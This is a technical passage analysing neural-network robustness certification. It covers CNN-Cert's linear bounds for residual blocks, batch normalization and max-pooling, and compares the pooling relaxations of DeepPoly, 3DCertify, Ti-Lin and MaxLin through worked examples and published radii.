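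The small certified radius on ResNet-2 therefore mostly reflects the network's low robustness. The attack's average distortion on ResNet-2 is 0.0348, which is below the average radius of 0.0491 that CNN-Cert certifies on the plain four-layer network. If the two averages cover comparable images and targets, this proves that ResNet-2 is the less robust of the two networks in l_∞. Two trained networks are too few to prove that residual networks are less robust in general.

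With adaptive bounds, the l_∞ time per image rises from 2.25 seconds for ResNet-2 to 28 seconds for ResNet-4 and 64 seconds for ResNet-5. The time grows roughly as the 3.6th power of the number of blocks, close to the fourth power of depth in the narrow count for plain networks. Same-slope bounds take about as long as adaptive ones, so the program probably computes two sets of coefficients in both cases.

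The example log in Boopathy and colleagues' repository lists the same l_∞ radii for ResNet-2 as the paper, 0.01832 and 0.01971. For the sigmoid version, the log lists 0.00597, while the paper gives 0.0063.

The derivation works for any activation function, but the results for smooth activations vary a lot. On ResNet-3, the l_∞ radii are 0.0042 for sigmoid, 0.0058 for tanh and 0.0048 for arctan, well below the 0.0202 for ReLU. On ResNet-5, all three are above the ReLU radius, and sigmoid has the largest at 0.0110. Each network was trained separately, so the differences come from the weights as well as the bounds.

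### Why adaptive bounds do worse on ResNet-5

The two ResNet-5 columns, by contrast, use the same trained network, so different weights can't explain why adaptive bounds certify a smaller l_2 radius (0.0283) than same-slope bounds (0.0361). Boopathy and colleagues do not comment on this reversal.

The adaptive rule's smallest-area criterion does not account for how a neuron's output combines with the rest of the network. A single neuron with a skip connection shows the problem. Let x lie in [−1, 1.2], where the rule selects slope 1, and compare the earlier block x − ReLU(x) with x + ReLU(x), in which the two paths reinforce each other.

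| Lower line for the ReLU | Area below the ReLU | Upper limit of x − ReLU(x) | Lower limit of x + ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 (adaptive) | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |
| Slope 0.545 (same-slope) | 0.60 | 0.55 | −1.55 |
| Slope 0 | 0.72 | 1.2 | −1 |
| True value | – | 0 | −1 |

The line with slope 1 leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU. It gives the exact limit for x − ReLU(x) but the worst limit for x + ReLU(x), because the final limit depends on the error at one input, while the area measures the error over the whole range. For x + ReLU(x), the worst input is x = −1. There, the line with slope 1 is 1 below the ReLU, the same-slope line is 0.545 below it, and the line with slope 0 touches it.

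In this case, slope 1 gives a worse limit than bounding the branches separately, which gives the exact limit of −1. Xu and colleagues note that always using slope 0 makes the relaxation provably tighter than interval arithmetic. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) also analyses versions of CROWN's relaxation with one fixed lower slope for all neurons. However, fixing the slope at 0 gives the worst limit in the table for x − ReLU(x).

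*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* calls lines neuron-wise tightest if they minimize the enclosed region for each neuron, and network-wise tightest if they remain the tightest after propagation through the whole network. It proves that neuron-wise tightest lines keep their advantage through one layer. Network-wise tightest lines are known for monotonous networks, such as those with no negative weights. The block x + ReLU(x) is one example. Its output is smallest when x is smallest, so the best lower line touches the ReLU at the left end of the range. No such simple rule applies to ordinary trained networks, which mix positive and negative weights.

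ResNet-5 has ten convolutions inside its blocks, so a poor choice of line in one block can loosen the ranges in all the later ones. This could cause the reversal, but the published averages are not enough to confirm it. They also do not explain why the l_∞ radius improves slightly while the other two get worse. With ten images, a large loss on two or three of them could produce the whole difference.

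As with the Lipschitz bound, a safeguard is to run both versions and keep the larger radius for each image. On these ten images, this would give an average l_2 radius of at least 0.0361 and would take about twice the computing time.

### Comparing networks with and without batch normalization

Boopathy and colleagues also trained the four-layer MNIST network with batch normalization. Its certified radii are about a fifth of those for the same architecture without batch normalization.

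| Four layers, 5 filters | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With batch normalization, certified | 0.0105 | 0.0333 | 0.0604 |
| With batch normalization, attack | 0.0785 | 0.8678 | 6.1088 |
| Without, certified | 0.0492 | 0.1794 | 0.3363 |
| Without, attack | 0.1488 | 3.1407 | 14.4516 |

CNN-Cert presents the smaller bounds for batch-normalized networks as a possible insight into how architecture relates to certified robustness. The comparison is too weak to show that batch normalization harms robustness.

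In l_∞, the average minimum distortion lies between 0.0105 and 0.0785 with batch normalization and between 0.0492 and 0.1488 without it. These intervals overlap, as they do in the other two norms, so the network with batch normalization could be the more robust one. The attack's upper bound falls much less with batch normalization than the certified lower bound does, by a factor of 1.9 in l_∞ compared with 4.7. Either the attack was relatively weaker on the normalized network or the certificate is looser there.

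The batch normalization step is exact, so it does not directly loosen the bounds. With its layers merged into the convolutions, the normalized network is a plain four-layer network with different weights, which result from training. The ReLU relaxations can be looser for those weights. This experiment has one training run per design, with hyperparameters tuned for validation accuracy. Another run of either design could give a different radius, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

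Repeated experiments support the idea that batch normalization makes ordinarily trained networks easier to attack. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer convolutional network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with and without batch normalization, using five random seeds for each. Batch normalization raised accuracy on clean images from 92.6% to 94.5%, but lowered accuracy under an l_∞ PGD attack of size 0.03 from 27% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the same attack fell from 53% to 36%. The drop was smaller for a residual network, from 20% with Fixup, an initialization method that reduces the need for batch normalization, to 15% with batch normalization.

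*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also reports that removing the batch normalization layers made its models more robust to attacks but noticeably less accurate on the test set. Both works measured robustness against particular attacks, so they do not show how removing these layers affects certified radii.

When the training objective includes certified bounds, the effect can be reversed. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reports an experiment with five runs per setting, using a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and l_∞ perturbations of 8/255. The experiment measures verified error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that interval arithmetic fails to certify.

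| Batch normalization | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| After convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| After convolutions and the hidden fully connected layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |

The standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points, so the gain of 2.4 points in the longer runs is much larger than the noise. The clean error also fell, from 57.1% to 53.8%. The paper's explanation is that interval arithmetic has no error on a ReLU that stays inactive, so training for certified bounds makes too many neurons inactive. Batch normalization moves the ranges back towards zero and keeps more neurons in use.

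## LeNet with max-pooling

Unlike batch normalization and average pooling, max-pooling is nonlinear, so it needs a relaxation. Boopathy and colleagues tested theirs on an MNIST classifier similar to LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading digits. They also trained a version without pooling, which applies the same convolutions to larger grids. CNN-Cert certifies an average l_∞ radius of 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without it. The smaller radius could mean that pooling makes this network easier to attack, or only that it makes the network harder to certify. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how tightly CNN-Cert bounds the maximum.

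### Why a maximum is harder to enclose than a ReLU

A ReLU is the maximum of its input and zero. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) treats it as a special case of a maximum over several inputs. This case is easy to bound from above because the chord joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range is the tightest upper line at every point. Any line above the ReLU must be at least as high as the chord at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between.

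With two or more varying inputs, there is usually no single best plane. (With more than two inputs it is strictly a hyperplane, but "plane" will do.) *Set characterizations and convex extensions for geometric convex-hull proofs* (2021) derives the lowest concave upper bound for n inputs between 0 and 1, which is

min{x₁ + … + xₙ, 1}.

This consists of two planes. The sum is tighter when the inputs are all close to 0, and the constant 1 is tighter when several of them are large. Backward substitution can replace the pooling output with only one linear function, so whichever plane it uses will be too high somewhere. The lower bound has a similar problem. Each input is a valid lower bound on the maximum, but which input is largest can change within the ball.

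Max-pooling also makes the approximation harder to avoid. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe how verifiers use intermediate bounds to prove that a function stays on one of its linear pieces. The maximum over a 2-by-2 window has four pieces, compared with two for a ReLU, and the bounds must show that one input is larger than the other three.

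The designers of one benchmark seem to have expected this difficulty. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes two MNIST classifiers that a team contributed to the competition. Verifiers had five minutes to certify l_∞ radii of 0.02 and 0.04 for the classifier with average pooling, and seven minutes to certify a radius of only 0.004 for the one with max-pooling.

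### Fitting the upper plane

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs in one pooling window, with intermediate bounds l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i. CNN-Cert first discards every input that can never be the largest. If u_i ≤ l_j for some other input j, then x_i never exceeds x_j, so removing it does not change the maximum. If only one input remains, the pooling output equals that input and the step is exact. Otherwise, each remaining input's upper bound is above the lower bounds of all the others.

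The ranges form a box, and a plane over this box has n slopes and one constant. Boopathy and colleagues make the plane exact at n corners of the box, the ones where one input is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. The maximum at such a corner is u_i. That leaves one free number, γ, which is the height of the plane at the corner where every input is at its lower limit. The upper plane is then

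U(x) = γ + Σ_i s_i (x_i − l_i), with s_i = (u_i − γ)/(u_i − l_i).

Moving x_i from l_i to u_i adds u_i − γ, which takes the plane from γ to u_i as required.

To choose γ, the method starts from the value that makes the slopes add up to 1:

γ₀ = (Σ_i u_i/(u_i − l_i) − 1) / Σ_i 1/(u_i − l_i).

If all inputs rise by the same amount, the maximum rises by that amount too, and a plane whose slopes add up to 1 does the same. The method then clips γ₀ to lie between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit:

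γ = min{max{γ₀, max l_i}, min u_i}.

This keeps every slope between 0 and 1. If γ were below some l_i, that input's slope would be greater than 1, and if γ were above some u_i, the slope would be negative.

Only the upper of these two limits can affect γ. When γ equals the largest lower limit, the input with that limit has a slope of exactly 1 and the others have positive slopes, so the slopes sum to more than 1. The slopes shrink as γ grows, so γ₀, where they sum to 1, must be larger. The upper limit can affect γ when a window has three or more inputs. For the ranges [0, 1], [0, 4] and [0, 4], γ₀ is 4/3, which would give the first input a slope of −1/3. Clipping to γ = 1 gives slopes of 0, 0.75 and 0.75.

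### Why the upper plane is valid

The plane equals the maximum at n corners of the box, but it must also be at least as high as the maximum everywhere else. Boopathy and colleagues prove this in three cases. Let t_i = (x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i) be the fraction of the way x_i lies from l_i to u_i, and let T be the sum of these fractions.

- **T = 1.** The point is a weighted average of the n corners where the plane is exact, with weights t_i. The maximum is a convex function, so its value at a weighted average of points is no more than the weighted average of its values there. The plane is linear, so it equals that average.
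- **T > 1.** Hold the largest input still and lower the others until T = 1. The maximum stays the same. The plane cannot rise, because no slope is negative. It is high enough at the end of the move, so it was high enough at the start.
- **T < 1.** Raise the largest input until T = 1, which happens at or before its upper limit. The maximum rises by the full amount of the move, and the plane rises by no more than that, because no slope exceeds 1. So the plane was high enough before the move as well.

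In the appendix, the second case lowers all the other inputs by the same amount δ. This could push an input below its range, where the argument for T = 1 fails. Stopping each input at its own lower limit fixes this, and it always gets T down to 1 because the largest input contributes at most 1 by itself.

The proof does not depend on γ₀. Any γ between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit gives a valid upper plane, so the rule that the slopes should add up to 1 is a design choice.

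### The lower plane

The lower plane has the same slopes as the upper one. Writing G for their sum, it is

L(x) = η + Σ_i s_i (x_i − η),

where η is a constant that depends on G. If M is the maximum, every x_i is at most M, and since the slopes are not negative,

L(x) ≤ η + G(M − η) = M + (G − 1)(M − η).

The plane is valid if the last term is never positive. There are again three cases.

- **G = 1.** The term is zero for any η, and L is a weighted average of the inputs.
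- **G > 1.** The method sets η to the largest upper limit. M never exceeds it, so the term is zero or negative.
- **G < 1.** The method sets η to the smallest lower limit. M never falls below it, so the term is again zero or negative.

The case G < 1 never arises in practice. It would require the lower clipping limit to take effect, which the discarding step rules out.

The case G > 1 does arise, and it can give very loose bounds. In the example with ranges [0, 1], [0, 4] and [0, 4], G is 1.5 and the planes are

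0.75x₂ + 0.75x₃ − 2 ≤ max(x₁, x₂, x₃) ≤ 0.75x₂ + 0.75x₃ + 1.

The upper and lower planes are 3 apart everywhere, although the maximum can only vary between 0 and 4. When all three inputs are 0, the lower plane is at −2.

Backward substitution then works as it does for an activation function, with planes in place of lines. Each pooling output depends only on its own window in its own channel, so the kernels stay local. By the earlier rule for strides, a window of width 2 with stride 2 turns a kernel of width 3 on the pooled grid into one of width 6 on the grid before pooling.

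### An example with two inputs

Suppose x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. Neither input can be discarded. Both ranges have width 2, so

γ₀ = (2/2 + 3/2 − 1)/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5,

which needs no clipping. The slopes are (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25 and (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75, and the planes are

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ ≤ max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75.

| Corner (x₁, x₂) | Lower plane | True maximum | Upper plane |
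|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | 2.75 | 3 | 3.5 |

The upper plane is exact at the two middle corners, as intended. At the last corner it reaches 3.5, although the maximum never exceeds 3.

For two inputs, these planes are equivalent to the same-slope ReLU bounds. The maximum equals x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the difference x₂ − x₁ lies in [−1, 3]. Bounding that ReLU with Fast-Lin's two lines of slope 0.75 gives the planes above. The same holds whenever the two inputs' ranges overlap.

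The overshoot can reduce the certified radius. Consider the input (1, 2) and a classifier whose margin is 3.2 − max(x₁, x₂). The ranges above correspond to the l_∞ ball of radius 1, where the true margin is at least 0.2 but the upper plane only guarantees −0.3. For a general radius ε, the maximum can reach 2 + ε, so ρ_min is 1.2. Up to ε = 0.5, the method discards x₁ and is exact. Beyond that, the upper plane reaches 1.5 + 2ε, which grows twice as fast as the true maximum, so the certified radius is 0.85.

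Here the method could use the largest upper limit, 3, and get the exact answer. This is less useful in the middle of a network, because replacing the pooling output with a constant removes its dependence on the pixels. The effects of the pooling output could then no longer cancel against those of other paths.

### How the error grows with the window

Now let all n inputs range over [0, 1]. Then γ₀ = (n − 1)/n and every slope is 1/n. If x̄ is the average of the inputs, the planes are

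x̄ ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ x̄ + (n − 1)/n.

The lower plane is average pooling. CNN-Cert in effect treats max-pooling as average pooling plus an unknown offset between 0 and (n − 1)/n.

| Window | Inputs | Distance between the planes | Highest value of the upper plane | Lower plane when one input is 1 and the rest are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
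| 3 by 3 | 9 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.11 |

The true maximum is 1 in the last two columns. As the window grows, the upper plane approaches twice that value, and the lower plane barely changes in response to a single bright input.

This upper plane is a weighted average of the two planes in the best concave bound, with weight 1/n on the sum x₁ + … + xₙ and (n − 1)/n on the constant 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the sum alone and γ = 1 gives the constant alone, and both are valid bounds. The constant removes the overshoot but does not depend on the inputs. For a 2-by-2 window, CNN-Cert's plane is exact only where the inputs add up to 1.

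### Windows after a ReLU

Pooling windows in real networks often come close to the case of equal ranges starting at 0. A pooling layer usually follows an activation layer, and if a neuron's range before a ReLU crosses zero, its range afterwards is [0, u]. When all the neurons in a window are like this, all the lower limits are 0 and the method can't discard any of the neurons, however much their upper limits differ. The upper limits are often similar too, because neighbouring neurons apply the same filter to overlapping patches of the image.

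Pooling windows are easier to bound when some of their neurons are always inactive or always active. An inactive neuron always outputs 0, so the method can discard it if the window contains another neuron. A neuron that is always active has a positive lower bound, which may be high enough to rule out its neighbours as the maximum. Both kinds of neuron become rarer as the perturbation grows and more pre-activation ranges cross zero.

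The errors of the two layers also add up. Take a 2-by-2 window of neurons with values y₁ to y₄, each between −1 and 1, and write ȳ for their average. With same-slope lines, each ReLU output lies between 0.5y_i and 0.5(y_i + 1). Pooling them gives

| After the four ReLUs | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range from the bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.5ȳ | 0.5ȳ + 0.5 | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
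| Max-pooling | 0.5ȳ | 0.5ȳ + 1.25 | [−0.5, 1.75] | [0, 1] |

The bounds are 2.5 times as far apart with max-pooling, and the additional 0.75 comes entirely from the pooling planes.

The planes also do not account for dependence between the inputs in a window. Suppose x₂ is always x₁ + 0.5, with x₁ between 0 and 1. Then the maximum is always x₂. But the ranges [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5] overlap, so the method keeps both inputs and relaxes the maximum. Neighbouring neurons depend on many of the same pixels, so the inputs in real windows probably have a weaker form of this dependence.

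### Measured radii with and without pooling

Alongside the two LeNets, Boopathy and colleagues tested a seven-layer MNIST network with two max-pooling layers, two convolutions with 32 filters and two with 64. All three networks use ReLUs, and the radii are again averages over ten images with random target classes.

| Network | Norm | Same-slope bounds | Adaptive bounds | Attack | Attack divided by adaptive radius |
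|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | l_∞ | 0.0113 | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 14 |
| | l_2 | 0.0617 | 0.0654 | 5.1327 | 78 |
| | l_1 | 0.1688 | 0.1794 | 21.6101 | 120 |
| LeNet without pooling | l_∞ | 0.0234 | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 4.5 |
| | l_2 | 0.1680 | 0.2051 | 3.7831 | 18 |
| | l_1 | 0.5425 | 0.6655 | 22.2273 | 33 |
| Seven layers with pooling | l_∞ | 0.0068 | 0.0079 | 0.1902 | 24 |
| | l_2 | 0.0277 | 0.0324 | 4.9397 | 152 |
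| | l_1 | 0.0542 | 0.0638 | 19.6854 | 309 |

Removing the pooling layers multiplies LeNet's certified radius by 2.3 in l_∞, 3.1 in l_2 and 3.7 in l_1. The small sample is unlikely to explain differences this large. With 100 images, the pooled LeNet's l_∞ radius is 0.0124, compared with 0.0120 on the smaller sample, though there is no 100-image result for the version without pooling.

On the seven-layer network, the attack's perturbations are 24 times as large as the certified l_∞ radius, the widest gap among the paper's MNIST networks with ReLUs. Certifying this network takes about 192 seconds per image, compared with 9.5 for LeNet. Its depth and larger number of filters probably contribute to both the gap and the certification time.

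The pooling planes depend only on the ranges of their inputs, so they work after any activation function. For separately trained LeNets with smooth activations, the certified l_∞ radii are 0.0124 for sigmoid, 0.0153 for arctan and 0.0170 for tanh, compared with 0.0120 for the ReLU version.

### Fragile network or loose planes?

Boopathy and colleagues find it interesting that LeNet has much larger certified radii without pooling. They take this, like the batch normalization result, as an insight into how architecture affects certified robustness. CNN-Cert does guarantee more robustness for the version without pooling, but that version is not necessarily harder to attack.

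With pooling, the attacks needed perturbations 38% larger in l_∞ and 36% larger in l_2, which suggests that the network became more robust in those norms, and 3% smaller in l_1. The certificates shrank, but if pooling had made the network two or three times as fragile, we would expect the attacks to succeed with smaller perturbations too. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, accordingly attribute the smaller certificates to the planes, which they say fail to capture the characteristics of max-pooling.

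The gain from adaptive ReLU bounds also fits this explanation. It is 17% in l_∞ for LeNet without pooling, but only 6% with pooling. Adaptive bounds improve the ReLU lines but don't change the pooling planes, so they should help less when most of the error comes from pooling. This is weaker evidence, because the gain is 16% on the seven-layer network, which also has pooling.

For the pooled LeNet in l_2, CNN-Cert barely improves on the global Lipschitz bound, even though it tracks every neuron and the Lipschitz bound only multiplies each layer's worst case. Over 100 images, CNN-Cert certifies a radius of 0.0678 with adaptive bounds and 0.0638 with same-slope bounds, compared with 0.0672 for the Lipschitz bound. Without pooling, CNN-Cert's radius is about three times the Lipschitz radius (0.2051 compared with 0.0658).

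The best evidence that the network with pooling is actually less robust comes from CLEVER, which Boopathy and colleagues also ran on both networks. Its l_∞ score is 0.0714 with pooling and 0.1261 without, and pooling also lowers the scores in the other two norms by nearly half. CLEVER doesn't use CNN-Cert's planes, so loose planes can't explain these lower scores. But CLEVER only gives an estimate, and its score of 0.1261 is above the attack average of 0.1240.

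The attack results have a similar weakness. Max-pooling passes a gradient back only to the largest input in each window, which could make small perturbations harder to find with a gradient-based search. The larger perturbations on the pooled network may therefore reflect a less effective attack.

The certificates and attacks together give a range for each network's average minimum distortion. In l_∞, the range is 0.0120 to 0.1705 with pooling and 0.0273 to 0.1240 without. The second range lies inside the first, so either network could be more robust. The ranges also overlap in l_2 and l_1. Even exact values would not show whether pooling in general reduces robustness, because this comparison, like the one for batch normalization, uses only one trained network per design.

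The planes' contribution to the difference between the certificates is easier to measure, since this only requires certifying the same trained network with tighter planes. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* that tighter planes raise the pooled LeNet's l_∞ radius from 0.0120 to 0.0209. This closes more than half of the gap to the version without pooling.

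## Tighter bounds for max-pooling

MaxLin, which computed the larger radius of 0.0209 for the pooled LeNet, keeps CNN-Cert's procedure and changes only the planes that bound each pooling maximum. Several other programs choose these planes differently, and a few use something other than a single pair of planes.

The two-input example from the last section shows what there is to choose from. For x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], the lowest concave upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) is

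min{0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂ + 1.5}.

A method that needs a single plane can use either of these two, a mixture of them, or a looser plane. CNN-Cert's upper plane, 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75, is the average of the two.

### DeepPoly's constant and 3DCertify's search

DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and three colleagues published in 2019, has the simplest rule. If one input's lower limit is above every other input's upper limit, the pooling output equals that input. Otherwise the lower plane is the input with the largest lower limit, and the upper plane is a constant, the largest upper limit in the window. In the example this gives

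x₂ ≤ max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 3.

This is the constant bound from the last section, which never overshoots but leaves nothing to cancel against other paths.

3DCertify, a 2021 verifier for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, builds on DeepPoly but searches for an upper plane instead of using the constant. It generates candidate planes by applying the double description method, an algorithm that converts between the corners of a polytope and its faces, to the graph of the maximum over the box. According to *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, 3DCertify then computes the highest value of each candidate and keeps the candidate for which this value is lowest. In the example, the candidates are the two planes above, which reach 4 and 3 within the box, so the search would choose 0.5x₂ + 1.5. The search takes time because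 a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which means 4 in the example, 16 for a 2-by-2 window and 512 for a 3-by-3 window.

### Ti-Lin and the smallest volume for one layer

In their 2022 program Ti-Lin, Xiao and colleagues applied the smallest-area criterion behind the adaptive ReLU bounds to pooling, where the area becomes a volume. For a plane over a box, this volume equals the volume of the box times the plane's height at the centre. The best upper plane by this criterion is therefore the valid one that is lowest at the centre, and the best lower plane is the valid one that is highest there. These are the neuron-wise tightest bounds for pooling.

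The lower plane is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. It equals the true maximum at the centre of the box, so no valid lower plane can be higher there.

For the upper plane, let u_i, u_j and u_k be the three largest upper limits in the window, in descending order, and let l_max be the largest lower limit. If l_i ≥ u_j, the output equals x_i. Otherwise, consider the planes

U_b(x) = b + (u_i − b)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i) + (u_j − b)/(u_j − l_j) · (x_j − l_j).

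Ti-Lin uses the plane with b = max{l_max, u_k}. It presents this as separate cases, depending on whether l_i, l_j or u_k is the largest, but this formula covers them all. A window with two inputs has no u_k, so b = l_max. In the example, b = 1 and the plane is 0.5x₁ + x₂.

No valid upper plane has a smaller volume than U_b. At the corner where x_i is at its upper limit and every other input is at its lower limit, the maximum is u_i. At the opposite corner, where x_i is at its lower limit and the others are at their upper limits, the maximum is u_j. The centre of the box lies halfway between these corners, so the height of any valid upper plane there is at least (u_i + u_j)/2. Substituting the midpoints into U_b gives exactly this height.

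### MaxLin's plane has the same volume

MaxLin, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the same lower plane as Ti-Lin. Its upper plane follows only one input:

U(x) = u_j + (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i).

In the example, the slope is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, so the bounds are

x₂ ≤ max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.5x₂ + 1.5.

MaxLin's formula is also U_b, with b = u_j, which makes the second slope zero. Every b from max{l_max, u_k} to u_j gives a valid plane, and these planes all have the same height at the centre because b cancels out there. Ti-Lin uses the smallest b and MaxLin the largest. With two inputs, CNN-Cert's upper plane also belongs to this family, with b = 1.5 in the example.

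The highest value of the plane, u_i + u_j − b, depends on b. With MaxLin this value is u_i, the largest value the maximum itself can take.

The next table compares the planes in two cases. The first is the small classifier from the last section, with input (1, 2), margin 3.2 − max(x₁, x₂) and true radius 1.2. In the second, x₁ and x₂ also reach the output along another path, as with a skip connection, and we want a lower bound on 0.5x₁ + x₂ − max(x₁, x₂).

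| Upper bound | Height at the centre | Highest value | Certified radius, first use | Guaranteed minimum, second use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly: 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | −2 |
| CNN-Cert: 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Ti-Lin: 0.5x₁ + x₂ | 2.5 | 4 | 0.73 | 0 |
| MaxLin: 0.5x₂ + 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 | −1 |
| True value | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

Three of the four planes have the same volume, but their certificates differ, and their ranking reverses between the two uses. MaxLin is exact in the first use, where only the highest value matters, and Ti-Lin is exact in the second, where its coefficients cancel those of the other path. DeepPoly's constant plane has the largest volume but is also exact in the first use.

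So volume alone is not enough for choosing pooling planes, just as area alone was not enough for choosing the ReLU lines in a residual block. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) also notes that locally optimal relaxations may not give the tightest output bound.

The planes differ more in larger windows. Suppose a 2-by-2 window follows a ReLU layer and its inputs have the ranges [0, 1], [0, 0.9], [0, 0.8] and [0, 0.7].

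| Upper bound | Height at the centre | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| DeepPoly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ti-Lin | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| MaxLin | 0.95 | 1.00 |

CNN-Cert's plane is now the worst on both measures, worse even than a constant. Xiao and colleagues' 2022 measurements are consistent with this. They ran all the methods inside CNN-Cert's code and report that Ti-Lin's radii were up to 235.54% larger than CNN-Cert's (253.54% in the abstract) but at most 43.14% larger than DeepPoly's. DeepPoly's simple rule must therefore have certified more than twice CNN-Cert's radius on at least one network.

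### Measuring the volume of a whole block

Xiao and colleagues explain MaxLin's advantage over Ti-Lin differently. They argue that minimizing the volume for pooling alone leaves out the activation layer that usually comes just before it. They instead treat the two layers as one block and measure the volume between the block's bounds, which are functions of the values before the activation. They call bounds that minimize this volume "block-wise tightest" and prove that MaxLin's upper plane has this property when the chord bounds each ReLU from above.

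One step of the proof assumes that a plane's height at half the upper limits is half its height at the upper limits. That is true only if the plane has no constant term, and MaxLin's plane has one. The theorem still holds, by the argument about opposite corners. For a ReLU with range [l, u] crossing zero, the chord has height u/2 at the midpoint of that range, and u/2 is also the midpoint of the output range [0, u]. The chords therefore map the centre of the box before the ReLUs to the centre of the box after them, and the block's upper bound there is at least (u_i + u_j)/2.

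But every plane U_b reaches this minimum, including Ti-Lin's, so the two methods tie when the whole block is measured, at least for upper bounds that use the chord. Xiao and colleagues still found that MaxLin had a smaller average volume than Ti-Lin in a simulation with random ranges, which the published formulas do not explain. The lower peak of MaxLin's plane seems a better explanation for its larger radii, and minimizing that peak was one of the method's stated aims.

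### Changing only the planes inside CNN-Cert

To isolate the effect of the pooling planes, Xiao and colleagues put all three sets into CNN-Cert and kept the bounds for the activation functions the same. They certified 15 networks in three norms, using ten images per network. The table gives some of the average l_∞ radii.

| Network with max-pooling | CNN-Cert's planes | Ti-Lin's planes | MaxLin's planes | MaxLin's gain over CNN-Cert |
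|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 | 74% |
| MNIST, LeNet with sigmoid | 0.0168 | 0.0204 | 0.0257 | 52% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 | 58% |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 | 111% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 52% |
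| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 66% |

MaxLin's planes gave the largest radius in all 45 combinations of network and norm, improving on CNN-Cert's planes by 36% to 110.6% and on Ti-Lin's by 2% to 49%. Adaptive ReLU bounds had improved the pooled LeNet's l_∞ radius by only 6%, so on this network the choice of pooling planes matters much more than the choice of ReLU lines.

The pooled LeNet's l_2 radius rises from 0.0653 to 0.1175. The new radius is about 1.7 times the global Lipschitz bound but still well below CNN-Cert's radius for the LeNet without pooling.

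The new planes add almost no running time, because both rules only need the largest few limits in each window. LeNet takes about 10 seconds per image with any of the three, and the Tiny ImageNet network takes about three hours. On some of the deeper MNIST networks, the runs with MaxLin were faster, for example 16 minutes instead of 20 on the six-layer network.

### Where 3DCertify's search does better

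Xiao and colleagues made a second comparison in ERAN, a verification framework from ETH Zurich that includes DeepPoly. ERAN handles only l_∞ perturbations in these tests, which use the first ten test images of each dataset. The radii are not comparable with those from CNN-Cert, which come from different images.

On 11 networks, MaxLin's certified radii were 14 to 62% larger than DeepPoly's. They were also larger than 3DCertify's on ten of them, usually by a few percent but by 40% on one. The exception is a LeNet with sigmoid activations, where 3DCertify certified an average radius of 0.0147 and MaxLin 0.0145. 3DCertify took 1.01 minutes per image on that network, five times as long as MaxLin.

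A difference of 1.4% over ten images is small, but such an exception is to be expected because MaxLin uses one plane chosen by a fixed rule, 3DCertify compares several, and the block-wise theorem doesn't cover the sigmoid. Xiao and colleagues suggest only that the best verifier varies because networks have different weights.

The same planes also work outside image classification. A PointNet classifies a set of points in space and uses max-pooling to combine the features of all the points, so its pooling windows can be very large. For a PointNet with 64 input points and perturbations of 0.005, the share of objects certified was 32.6% with DeepPoly, 36.0% with Ti-Lin, 40.7% with 3DCertify and 47.7% with MaxLin. The order of 3DCertify and Ti-Lin is not settled, because the later Ti-Lin paper reports 28.1% for 3DCertify and 29.7% for Ti-Lin on a PointNet with the same description and perturbation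 size.

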